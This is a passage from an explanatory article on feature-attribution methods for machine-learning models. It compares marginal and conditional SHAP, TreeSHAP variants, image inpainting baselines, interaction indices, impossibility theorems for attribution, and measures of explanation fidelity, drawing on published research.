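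In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object to testing a model on unrealistic inputs, because it learns from real data and its behaviour elsewhere may be arbitrary. If a relationship between features always holds, a model can be rewritten without changing its output on real data, as with the extra 10 above. Such a rewrite can change the marginal scores but not the conditional ones.

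Frye and colleagues studied a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex, which produced a second network with the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores were similar for both networks. They conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias that the model still has.

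Supporters of the marginal version could call the same result a success. If the second network no longer responds to the sex column, a score of zero correctly indicates that the network doesn't use it. The conditional score instead reflects whether knowing a person's sex would help someone guess the network's output, which can be true even when the network ignores that column, because other columns may correlate with sex.

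Frye and colleagues' test with artificial outliers is harder to reinterpret because the right answer is known. In normal rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Marginal SHAP failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. It mixes readings of 0 from one row with readings of 1 from another, which creates new outliers, so its scores reflected the detector's output on rows that SHAP had made up. The conditional version failed much less often. However, Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact conditional distributions because they had generated the data, while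 users of real data have to estimate them.

### What each version breaks

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". To illustrate the marginal version's problem, they describe a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Keeping the first two values and drawing the third at random will almost always create a row that breaks this rule. They also point out that a dishonest developer can exploit such rows by building a model that discriminates on real data but not on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP uses.

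The conditional version has a different weakness. Its scores depend on which columns the analyst includes, even if the model's behaviour on real data stays the same. Suppose a table has columns A and B, and the expected output rises by 1 only when both values are known. Each column scores 1/2. Now add a column C that is an exact copy of B. Either copy is enough to complete the pair with A, so A raises the output in every order except those in which it comes first. A's score rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. The information in B now gets 1/3 in total instead of 1/2. If one auditor included the copy and another left it out, they would report different scores for what is effectively the same model.

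A conditional explanation can even give credit to a feature that isn't an input to the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on data about 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the conditional explanation, it received a share of the credit and the other features' scores shrank. They suggest this could help reveal a model's indirect reliance on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out, although a simple analysis of correlations could do the same.

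### Does the purpose settle it?

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on what the user wants to learn. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model and should get marginal scores. A biologist who wants to learn which genes matter cares less about any particular model and may prefer conditional scores.

They tested both cases. For loans, they trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their scores. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the output changes when the average replaces the feature. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature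 while the others stay fixed.

The gene experiment used real measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response determined by 40 of the 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones and ignore the rest. Conditional scores spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. Switching to an elastic net, a model that itself spreads weight across similar genes, had much the same effect with marginal scores. Fitting it took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

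*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) gives two examples with the same model and data distribution. In a court, the model predicts reoffending from past reoffending alone, but past reoffending correlates with race. The explanation should give race no credit, to show that the model does not use it. In a hospital, the model predicts heart attacks from heart rate alone, but heart rate correlates with obesity. Here, giving obesity some credit seems useful, since losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

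They propose splitting each conditional score into a direct part and a part that comes through related features. In the example with two equal features, x1's 0.25 is entirely direct and x2's 0.25 comes entirely through x1. This makes the credit for an ignored feature much less misleading. However, the direct parts are not marginal scores, do not add up to the prediction, and depend on impossible inputs. If the model adds 10 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, x1's direct part becomes 2.75 and its indirect part becomes −2.5, although the total is still 0.25.

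### Causal versions

The hospital example depends on obesity affecting heart rate rather than just accompanying it. Conditional SHAP cannot distinguish these two cases. *Causal Shapley values*, as Michiels and colleagues describe them, distinguish them by applying the do(...) operation to real characteristics instead of the model's inputs, so setting a patient's weight also changes whatever their weight affects. The method requires a diagram of which features cause which.

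According to Kumar and colleagues, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead averages only over orders in which causes are added before their effects, so it gives up the symmetry axiom.

Applied to the model f = x1 and the case (1, 1), the two methods give these scores:

| Why the features are equal | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
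| x2 causes x1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) |
| Something else causes both | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

In the second row, asymmetric Shapley values give all the credit to the feature that the model ignores, because it is the original cause. The data and the model are the same in all three rows, so the data alone are not enough to determine which row applies. The asymmetric method needs only partial causal knowledge, but Kumar and colleagues consider its sensitivity to that knowledge a significant limitation.

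### Two versions of TreeSHAP

*TreeSHAP* is a fast method for computing SHAP values for decision trees and models that combine many of them. Its original version was designed to estimate conditional scores. When it reaches a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went down it. It therefore needs no background data and creates no artificial rows.

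The weights reflect the tree's structure as well as the data. If a tree outputs x1 by checking only x1, TreeSHAP gives (0.5, 0) for the case (1, 1). A tree that checks x2 first and then x1 in both branches gives the same output for every possible input, but its scores for that case are (0.25, 0.25), because all the training rows in the branch for x2 = 1 also have x1 = 1. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Scott Lundberg, who created TreeSHAP with colleagues, told them it assumes "the distribution generated by the tree".

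Tests suggest that the original version does not reliably produce conditional scores. Aas and colleagues found that it could be highly inaccurate when features were related. In a comparison by Frye and colleagues, its scores were closer to marginal scores than to conditional ones, but it gave extra credit to the most predictive feature, which trees tend to split on first.

The other version of TreeSHAP computes marginal scores from background rows. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the SHAP package's tree explainer had changed to this method, and *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) reports that the 2020 version of TreeSHAP uses the marginal formula. Two analysts who present "TreeSHAP values" for the same model may therefore have computed different quantities.

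### Grey patches, blurred patches and generated ones

For images, the usual off values are a plain colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the original. Each can leave some evidence of the removed part or introduce something new. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared them with an *inpainter*, a neural network that fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. They removed the bird from each of 1,000 photographs and checked how often a classifier still named the right species.

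| What replaces the bird | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred copy | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring hides the least. In a separate test, the classifier still had an average confidence of 0.32 in the correct label when entire photographs were blurred. Grey hides the bird's colours but leaves its outline. Noise gives the lowest percentage, but it also leaves an outline and looks nothing like a real scene. A low percentage can therefore mean either that the evidence is gone or that the replacement has disrupted the classification.

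The second possibility is a form of *missingness bias*, in which the output changes because of the replacement and not because of what it hides. For one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs, a classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey square reduced this to 0.39. Greying out the background instead, with the car still visible, reduced it to 0.003. A method that measured importance by these drops would rate the background as more important than the car.

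Agarwal and Nguyen then replaced the grey patches in LIME with generated ones, leaving the rest of the method unchanged, and made the same substitution in two other explanation methods. In all three methods, explanations were about as accurate as before or more accurate on three standard tests, and they varied less when the settings changed. Inpainting a picture took 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, inpainting the 1,000 samples LIME needs for one explanation takes about 200 seconds.

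The inpainter works best when it removes an object from a scene. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid the background and left only a bird, the inpainter filled the gap with stray feathers and beaks. LIME hides random patches, so some of its samples will also hide the background around a visible object.

An inpainter is the image equivalent of the conditional version because it bases the replacement on what remains visible, and it has the same drawback. When part of the freight car was covered, the inpainter completed the car, so the classifier still had much of the evidence it needed. The covered part would then get a low score even if the classifier had relied on it. A grey patch would not restore the evidence, but the resulting picture would be unlike any the classifier was trained on.

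### Deleting words

Deletion is the simplest option for text, and it causes no difficulty for some models. A *bag-of-words* model receives only how many times each word occurs. Setting one count to zero produces an ordinary input, since most texts lack most words.

Models that read words in order are more sensitive to deletion. Removing "not" from "the food was not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, so the change in output measures what "not" contributes. Removing "food" leaves a broken sentence, so the change in output may partly measure how the model reacts to bad grammar. A neutral placeholder keeps the other words in position, but the model may never have seen it in a finished sentence. Generated words keep the sentence natural but can restore the missing meaning, just as the inpainter restored the freight car. Sarpong and Commey also mention paraphrases as reference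 inputs for text.

### Training a model to accept gaps

A model that has learned from incomplete inputs needs no replacement values. What its scores explain then depends on what it learned to predict.

The oldest approach is to train a separate model for every set of features and compare their predictions. Frye and colleagues did this with survey data on drug use, predicting whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for each set of answers, and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores, averaged over the dataset, of a single forest that used all ten answers. They also showed why. If a model predicts the true probability of an outcome, its conditional average given the features in S is simply the true probability given those features:

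E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] = P(y | x_S)

The model f does not appear on the right-hand side. For a perfect model, conditional scores therefore describe how informative each feature is about the outcome. Retraining measures this directly, so it cannot reveal the original model's errors and quirks.

Frye and colleagues also proposed training one additional model to estimate f's average output from partial inputs. This model is still trained to match f's behaviour on real data, so the scores remain conditional scores for f. Any errors in the additional model carry over into the scores.

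A developer can instead hide random features while training the model that will make the decisions. Inputs with missing features are then ordinary for the model, and its output on them shows how it handles incomplete information. But this training can change what the model relies on. In the example with two equal features, a model that always sees both can ignore x2. A model that sometimes has to predict without x1 will learn to use x2 in its place. Its scores for the case (1, 1) are (0.25, 0.25), and x2 now gets credit because the model uses it. A bank that retrained its model this way could explain its future decisions, but not those the old model made.

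### The dispute in 2026

Two papers propose compromises. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the marginal version's focus on interventions but restricts it to inputs that resemble real data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies the model's output by the data density p, so an impossible row contributes nothing. This keeps the extra 10 in the earlier example out of the scores. However, the scores now add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), where x′ is the baseline, so they no longer divide up the prediction itself, even though a loan applicant would expect them to.

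Neither compromise has ended the disagreement. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. It also cites Aas et al. and Frye et al. in support of the marginal version, although both papers argue for the conditional one, so even specialists can confuse the two sides.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* left out causal and manifold-restricted methods because they often need generative models or assumptions that do not suit systems with strict time limits. It compared eight simpler versions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None reliably made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation. Conditional scores raised the odds of greater confidence by 58%, while the 11% increase for marginal scores could have been due to chance.

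This comparison may understate what accurate conditional scores could do. The study used a fast model to approximate each version's scores. The top feature in these approximations matched that of a slower reference calculation in 63% of cases for the conditional version and 80% for the marginal one. The participants also judged whether cases were risky, which does not require separating what a model uses from what merely correlates with its output. An auditor looking for discrimination would need to separate the two.

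Sarpong and Commey do not recommend one version over another. In their ten-item checklist for publishing attributions, they ask researchers to state which version they used and what reference data it drew on. Readers of a SHAP chart could then tell whether a score of zero means that the model ignores a feature or that knowing the feature would not help predict the model's output.

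## What can be concluded from a feature's score?

SHAP's base value and scores add up exactly to the prediction, but when only some units are on, the base value plus those units' scores may not match the model's output. In the earlier two-unit example, the base value is 0.2 and the scores are 0.45 and 0.25. The table compares the sums with the model's outputs.

| Units on | Model | SHAP's sum | Error |
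|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Unit 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Both errors have the same cause. Unit 1 alone adds 0.3 to the output and unit 2 alone adds 0.1. If their effects were separate, the two units together would add 0.4, but they add 0.7. The extra 0.3 is their *interaction*:

0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3

Shapley's formula splits the interaction equally between the two units, so each score includes 0.15 of it. When only one unit is on, no interaction occurs, but the sum still includes that unit's 0.15.

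Local accuracy guarantees that the sum matches the model's output at only two settings, with every unit on and with every unit off. With ten units, the sum could be wrong at all the other 1,022 settings, so local accuracy does not imply fidelity.

### Which models SHAP describes exactly

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend this result to any number of features. They break the model's output down into a base value, a separate effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair, another for each group of three, and so on. SHAP's score for feature i is then

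φi = f_i + 1/2 Σ f_ij + 1/3 Σ f_ijk + ...

Here f_i is the feature's own effect, f_ij is its interaction with feature j, and each sum runs over all groups of that size that contain i. Every interaction is shared equally among the features involved, so a single score does not show how much of it is the feature's own effect.

If a model has no interactions, only f_i is left, and the model is a *generalised additive model* (GAM). It adds up one function per feature, which can be a straight line, a curve or a series of steps. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that marginal SHAP recovers these functions exactly, apart from a constant, even if the features are strongly correlated. Conditional SHAP does so only if the features are independent. When Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM on travel data and explained it with KernelSHAP, the scores for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve for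 that feature.

Many popular models are far from additive. In the same paper, a random forest that predicted income relied on interactions among many features at once. But such interactions do not always improve accuracy. Across four datasets, GAMs predicted fairly well compared with more complex models. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, also on these datasets, tended to be less accurate than GAMs despite having much stronger interactions.

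The scores themselves give no warning when a model is not additive. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, compare two models:

- f1 = x1 + x2 + x3
- f2 = x1 + 2·x2·x3

For the input (1, 1, 1), f1 and f2 both output 3. If the features are independent and average zero, SHAP gives every feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising x2 from 1 to 2 adds 1 to f1's output and 2 to f2's.

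### Giving interactions their own scores

An *interaction index* gives scores to groups of units as well as to single units. With one extra term for the pair, the two-unit example becomes

0.2 + 0.3·z1 + 0.1·z2 + 0.3·z1·z2

This matches the model in all four rows. With more units, an index that stops at pairs still needs a rule for handling interactions among three or more. Bordt and von Luxburg's *n-Shapley values* start from SHAP's scores and separate out the interactions step by step, up to groups of n features. When n is 1, they are ordinary SHAP scores, and when n equals the number of features, they give the full breakdown.

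Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar's *Faith-Shap* (2022) starts instead from KernelSHAP's regression. It keeps the weights but adds a term for every group up to a chosen size, so the result is the best fit of that form to all the coalitions. The usual axioms allow only one set of scores for single units but many for interactions, so earlier interaction indices needed further axioms to narrow these to one. Tsai and colleagues proved that, among indices that come from a weighted regression like this, only Faith-Shap satisfies the usual axioms.

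In their example, 11 people work on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A larger group produces one unit per person, minus a penalty for every pair because some pairs do not cooperate. If the penalty is 0.2, five people produce 5 − 10 × 0.2 = 3 units, but all 11 produce 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. The *Shapley-Taylor index* in the table is an earlier method that scores individuals by what they add on their own.

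| Method | Score per person | Score per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0 | none |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.191 |

The Shapley values are zero because 11 identical people share a total of zero. Only Faith-Shap's scores show that each person adds about one unit to the total and each pair reduces it by about 0.2.

The drawback is the number of scores. An explanation that scores every unit and every pair has 66 scores for 11 units and 465 for 30, and scoring groups of three as well adds 4,060 for 30 units. Bordt and von Luxburg's charts keep one bar per feature by dividing each interaction among the features involved, but a reader then cannot see which features interact.

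Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on functions shaped like a checkerboard, whose output comes entirely from one interaction. With enough samples, they could measure an interaction among three features precisely, but when the interaction involved seven features, they could detect it but not measure it precisely, even with a million samples. Small samples also produced false effects for smaller groups of features.

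Kumar and colleagues propose *Shapley residuals*, which add a warning to each score instead of adding more scores. A feature's residual is zero if the feature adds the same amount to every coalition, and it grows as those amounts diverge. In the two-unit example, unit 1 adds either 0.3 or 0.6, and its residual has a size of 0.15. For the model f2, the residual is zero for x1 but not for x2 or x3. The residual for x2 and x3 taken together is also zero, so they interact only with each other.

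Computing residuals requires the output for every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that practitioners may find residuals hard to understand.

### Does a high score mean that changing the feature would change the output?

Suppose a lending model uses only income. The applicant earns £30,000, and the background data consists of two people, who earn £20,000 and £50,000. The table gives the outputs of three invented models, each linear between the incomes shown.

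| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| £40,000 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| £50,000 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Background average | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| SHAP score for income | +10 | +10 | −10 |

With a single feature, the SHAP score is the prediction minus the background average. Income has a score of +10 in both models A and B, but earning £1,000 more would raise model A's prediction by one point and lower model B's by one point. Model C's prediction always rises with income, yet income's score is −10 because the applicant's 50 is below the average of 60.

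Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which PNAS published in 2024, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem has three important assumptions:

- *Completeness*: this is local accuracy, with the average output over the background data as the base value.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its function would get on its own.
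- *A rich model class*: the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that behave in a given way near the case and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The background data must also include some values outside the range the user is asking about. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem concerns a user who tries to work out from the scores how the model responds to small changes in one feature. For example, the user might want to know whether the output rises or falls as income increases. Take "rises" as the default answer. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly keeping the default when the output does rise, and *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the output falls. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the user considers possible. For any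 rule based only on the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Always answering "falls" achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both pairs add up to 1, and no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee a higher total.

The proof works like the table above. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the case, then change it elsewhere until the background average produces whatever score they want. A model that rises near the case and one that falls there can then have the same score, so a rule that uses only the score must give the same answer for both.

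A worst-case result may not be very informative about the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a result about averages and with experiments. For simple curves of the form ax^n − x with a random coefficient a, the score and the slope have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time under the conditions they set.

Ten neural networks were trained on each of five tables and three image collections. Each test moved one feature by up to 10% of its range to check whether the feature's score predicted the direction of the change in output, or predicted whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost all the tests.

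The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not complete. LIME and methods based on the model's slope did much better than chance on some of the tables, but not on images. However, the version of LIME tested samples close to the case, unlike the default version for tables.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the model can be complicated, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit that applies even to very simple functions. Individual scores can fail to represent these functions when they have just one group of correlated features. The paper also proves that scores for groups of features can avoid the problem.

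### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and querying the model to answer it. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help can ask the bank to resubmit the form with a higher income. One extra query would distinguish model A from model B in the table above.

They also calculate how many queries are enough to find out whether the model reacts to a feature. Let δ be the range over which the feature varies, ε the smallest change in output that matters, and L the steepest slope the model can have. The test tries n random values of the feature within the range. It never reports an effect when there is none, and the probability that it detects a real one is at least

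1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

Suppose the feature varies by 0.05, a change of 0.01 in the output matters, and the slope is at most 1. Five queries then give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features vary together, as with the pixels of a watermark. For ten features and the same limits, a probability of 90% takes about 20,000 queries. This guarantee requires a limit on the model's slope, but the impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP under such a limit.

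A direct query answers only the question the user asks, so an analyst who does not yet know which features to examine would still need a way to choose them. The analyst could use feature scores to make a shortlist. The answer to a query also applies only to the model, so entering a higher income on the form could raise the model's score without making the applicant more likely to repay.

### Does a score of zero mean that the feature is irrelevant?

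A feature can have large effects that cancel out. Kumar and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied. For one light reading at hour 10, the four expected outputs were:

| Known to the model | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Light and hour | 0.01 |

The light reading raises the output by 0.16 when the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 when the hour is known. Its SHAP score is the average, −0.04, which looks negligible.

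Cancellation can also hide discrimination. In an invented example from the same paper, a university's model admits an applicant if g + d − 2dg is greater than zero. The variable g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. A woman who applies to the department with d = 1 gets 0, so the model rejects her, while a man with the same application gets 2. If g and d are independent and average zero, her SHAP scores for gender and department are both zero.

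In these examples, a user could defend the score as a fair average of opposite effects. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an example in which a feature with a score of zero is enough to determine the prediction. The model has two binary features, all four inputs are equally likely, and the explained case is (1, 1).

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
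| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When x1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of x2. The average output is 0.75 over all rows, 1 over rows with x1 = 1, and 1.25 over rows with x2 = 1. Adding x1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, so its score, the average of the two changes, is 0. The corresponding changes for x2 are 0.5 and 0, so its score is 0.25. Marginal and conditional SHAP agree here because the features are independent.

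Marques-Silva and colleagues judge the scores against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. In the example, x1 is sufficient by itself, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant, but SHAP's scores suggest the opposite.

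*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) gives a more concrete case. A college's model predicts one extracurricular activity for every honours student. For other students, the prediction depends on their home area and field of study. For an honours student from a city who studies science, the scores are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for home area and −0.5 for field of study. The model predicts 4 or 7 activities for arts students outside the honours programme, depending on their home area. If those predictions fall to 2 and 3, the honours student's score for honours status rises to 0.28. The prediction for honours students is still one activity, but the score changes because it is based on a comparison with all the other students.

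Marques-Silva and Huang also checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features. None had the extreme pattern in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero score. Some milder conflicts between scores and relevance were common, and one kind occurred in more than 99% of the functions.

### Corrected scores and the case for the original ones

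*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes these conflicts to the use of the model's average output as the value of a coalition, not to Shapley's formula, and proposes several replacements. In one of them, a coalition has the value 1 if its features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example with two features, x1 then scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

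However, these scores add up to 1, not to the gap between the prediction and the average, so a loan applicant could not use them to work out how many points a debt took off. If the model outputs a number, the user must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. With a classifier, only a change of class counts, so a debt that lowers an applicant's score from 95 to 61 would count as irrelevant if it never helped to take the score below the pass mark of 60.

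The main reply to the criticism is that Lundberg and Lee never claimed SHAP measures sufficiency. They defined the scores through changes in the model's expected output, and by that definition the scores in the example are correct. Learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 when x1 is unknown. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), though critical of SHAP, also distinguishes Shapley values from sufficiency. Shapley values need the average output for every set of features, whereas finding a minimal sufficient set only requires checking whether the prediction can change.

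This reply justifies the calculation but not the usual interpretation of the result. Marques-Silva and Huang point out that people take a score of zero to mean the feature contributed nothing. In the example, a user who believed this would ignore the one feature that guarantees the prediction.

### Do the scores describe the world?

Researchers often use SHAP and LIME to draw conclusions about customers, patients or markets. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found 150 business papers that used one of the two methods to explain a model. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. In one paper, they inferred which smartphone features customers prefer, and in another, what makes hotel guests satisfied.

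Conclusions about a feature's true effect on the target require the model to reflect the world correctly and the explanation to reflect the model correctly. Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions on artificial data in which the target was a weighted sum of the features. SHAP and LIME often failed to recover even the signs of the true effects, and they did worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

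Part of the reason is that SHAP's score depends on how far a feature's value is from its average. If each unit of a feature adds 2 to the target and the feature's average is 10, a value of 7 gets a score of −6, although the feature's effect is positive. Dividing the score by the difference from the average, −3, gives the correct effect of 2. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helped, as did averaging explanations over several accurate models, but neither removed the problem. They recommend using the scores to suggest hypotheses and then testing these by other means.

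A feature can also have a high score even though it is statistically independent of the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with a target Y and an independent feature X2. The other feature is X1 = Y − X2, so a model can recover Y exactly by adding X1 and X2. Suppose Y and X2 are each equally likely to be 1 or −1. When both are 1, X1 is 0, and marginal SHAP gives X2 a score of 1 and X1 a score of 0. Conditional SHAP, which some researchers prefer for learning about data, gives each feature a score of 0.5.

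X2 is a *suppressor variable*, one that improves predictions only by removing noise from another feature. In a more realistic example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure tends to vary with age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusual. A doctor who saw a high score for age might wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of disease. For the same reason, a high score for a protected characteristic does not prove that the model favours one group.

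### Matching the model without matching the data

An explanation with high fidelity to a model can still describe the data poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs across the whole dataset. The surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. The table shows how much of the variation in the real costs each model explained.

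| Model | R² on real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The network predicts better than the linear model because it has learned something non-linear. A linear surrogate cannot represent this, however well it matches the network overall, so it cannot explain why the network predicts better.

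It is less clear why the surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model. If the network had learned the true average cost for every type of person, its best linear approximation would be the same as the best linear model of the data. The gap between 0.67 and 0.78 must therefore come from errors in the network, the way the surrogate was fitted, or chance.

Another of Eshbaugh's experiments trained the network on house prices in middle-income areas. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both there and in the richest tenth of areas. Its typical error was 0.20 larger than the network's in the middle-income areas but 0.09 smaller in the richest ones, where the network predicted poorly. A user who checked only the fidelity would have missed this difference. These surrogates cover whole datasets, so the results apply most directly to people who combine many local explanations into a general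 account.

### Correlated features

*Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, June 2026) tests the assumption that a model's features are independent. It was published on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, and does not necessarily represent the Bank's views. It opens with the example of the Apple Card, which in 2019 appeared to give women lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input to the model. Attribution methods struggle to explain such a case because a standard explanation has no score for a feature that the model does not receive.

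Cickovic and Serafino created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.2. Each target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four types of model and compared the feature rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the true ranking, repeating the test 500 times. The rank correlation was close to 1 with independent features, but with correlated features the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values.

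The results show that it is risky to infer the true drivers of an outcome from one model's explanation, but not that the explanations misrepresented the models. The test compares the rankings with the process that generated the data, so a model that spread its weights wrongly among correlated features would fail even if its explanation were perfect. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that marginal SHAP describes an additive model exactly even if its features are correlated, so the fitted weights may account for some of the disagreement, at least for the linear regressions.

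Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features and reporting scores for the groups. They also recommend making "what if" changes to a model's inputs and examining how its outputs change, which is similar to the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues propose.

Even a perfect explanation method could not reliably rank strongly correlated features. Suppose income and spending are almost copies of each other. One model may rely on income and another on spending, and both may predict equally well. Correct explanations of the two models must then rank the features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking always puts one feature above the other, which is not what it means in Bilodeau and colleagues'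 theorem. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the four-line proof.

The paper's solution is to average the scores over many models, which gives strongly correlated features roughly equal scores. An analyst could then report that income and spending matter, but not which matters more.

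## How is fidelity measured, and how well do LIME and SHAP do?

Researchers test explanations in two main ways. Some alter the input and check whether the model's output changes as the scores imply. Others explain a model simple enough to work out the true contributions and compare them with the scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) collects eight measures of the first kind and proves that some of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Calling SHAP more faithful than LIME, or the reverse, therefore means little without naming the measure.

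### Comparing the surrogate's outputs with the model's

The LIME package reports a weighted R² for each explanation:

R² = 1 − Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z'))² / Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. R² is 1 if the surrogate matches the model on every sample, and 0 if it does only as well as always predicting f̄.

A surrogate's R² depends on the samples and their weights. In the loan example, it is 0.88 if all eight settings count equally, but only 0.71 on the three settings with exactly one switch off, which are the closest to the real application. A high R² means that the surrogate reproduces most of the variation in the model's outputs on the chosen inputs, but the units may still be the wrong ones, as with the sepia photograph.

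Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, summarize a model over a whole dataset by picking the features with the largest average SHAP scores and fitting a linear surrogate to the model's outputs. They use an unweighted R² to check how well the surrogate fits. In one of their examples, the output depends on the square of x1, and x1 is spread symmetrically around zero. x1 can then have the largest SHAP scores but a linear coefficient of zero, because the output rises as x1 moves away from zero in either direction. A reader who saw a low R² would know not to take that zero to mean that x1 is unimportant.

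### Removing parts of the input

*Infidelity*, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the size of the scores:

E[(φᵀI − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

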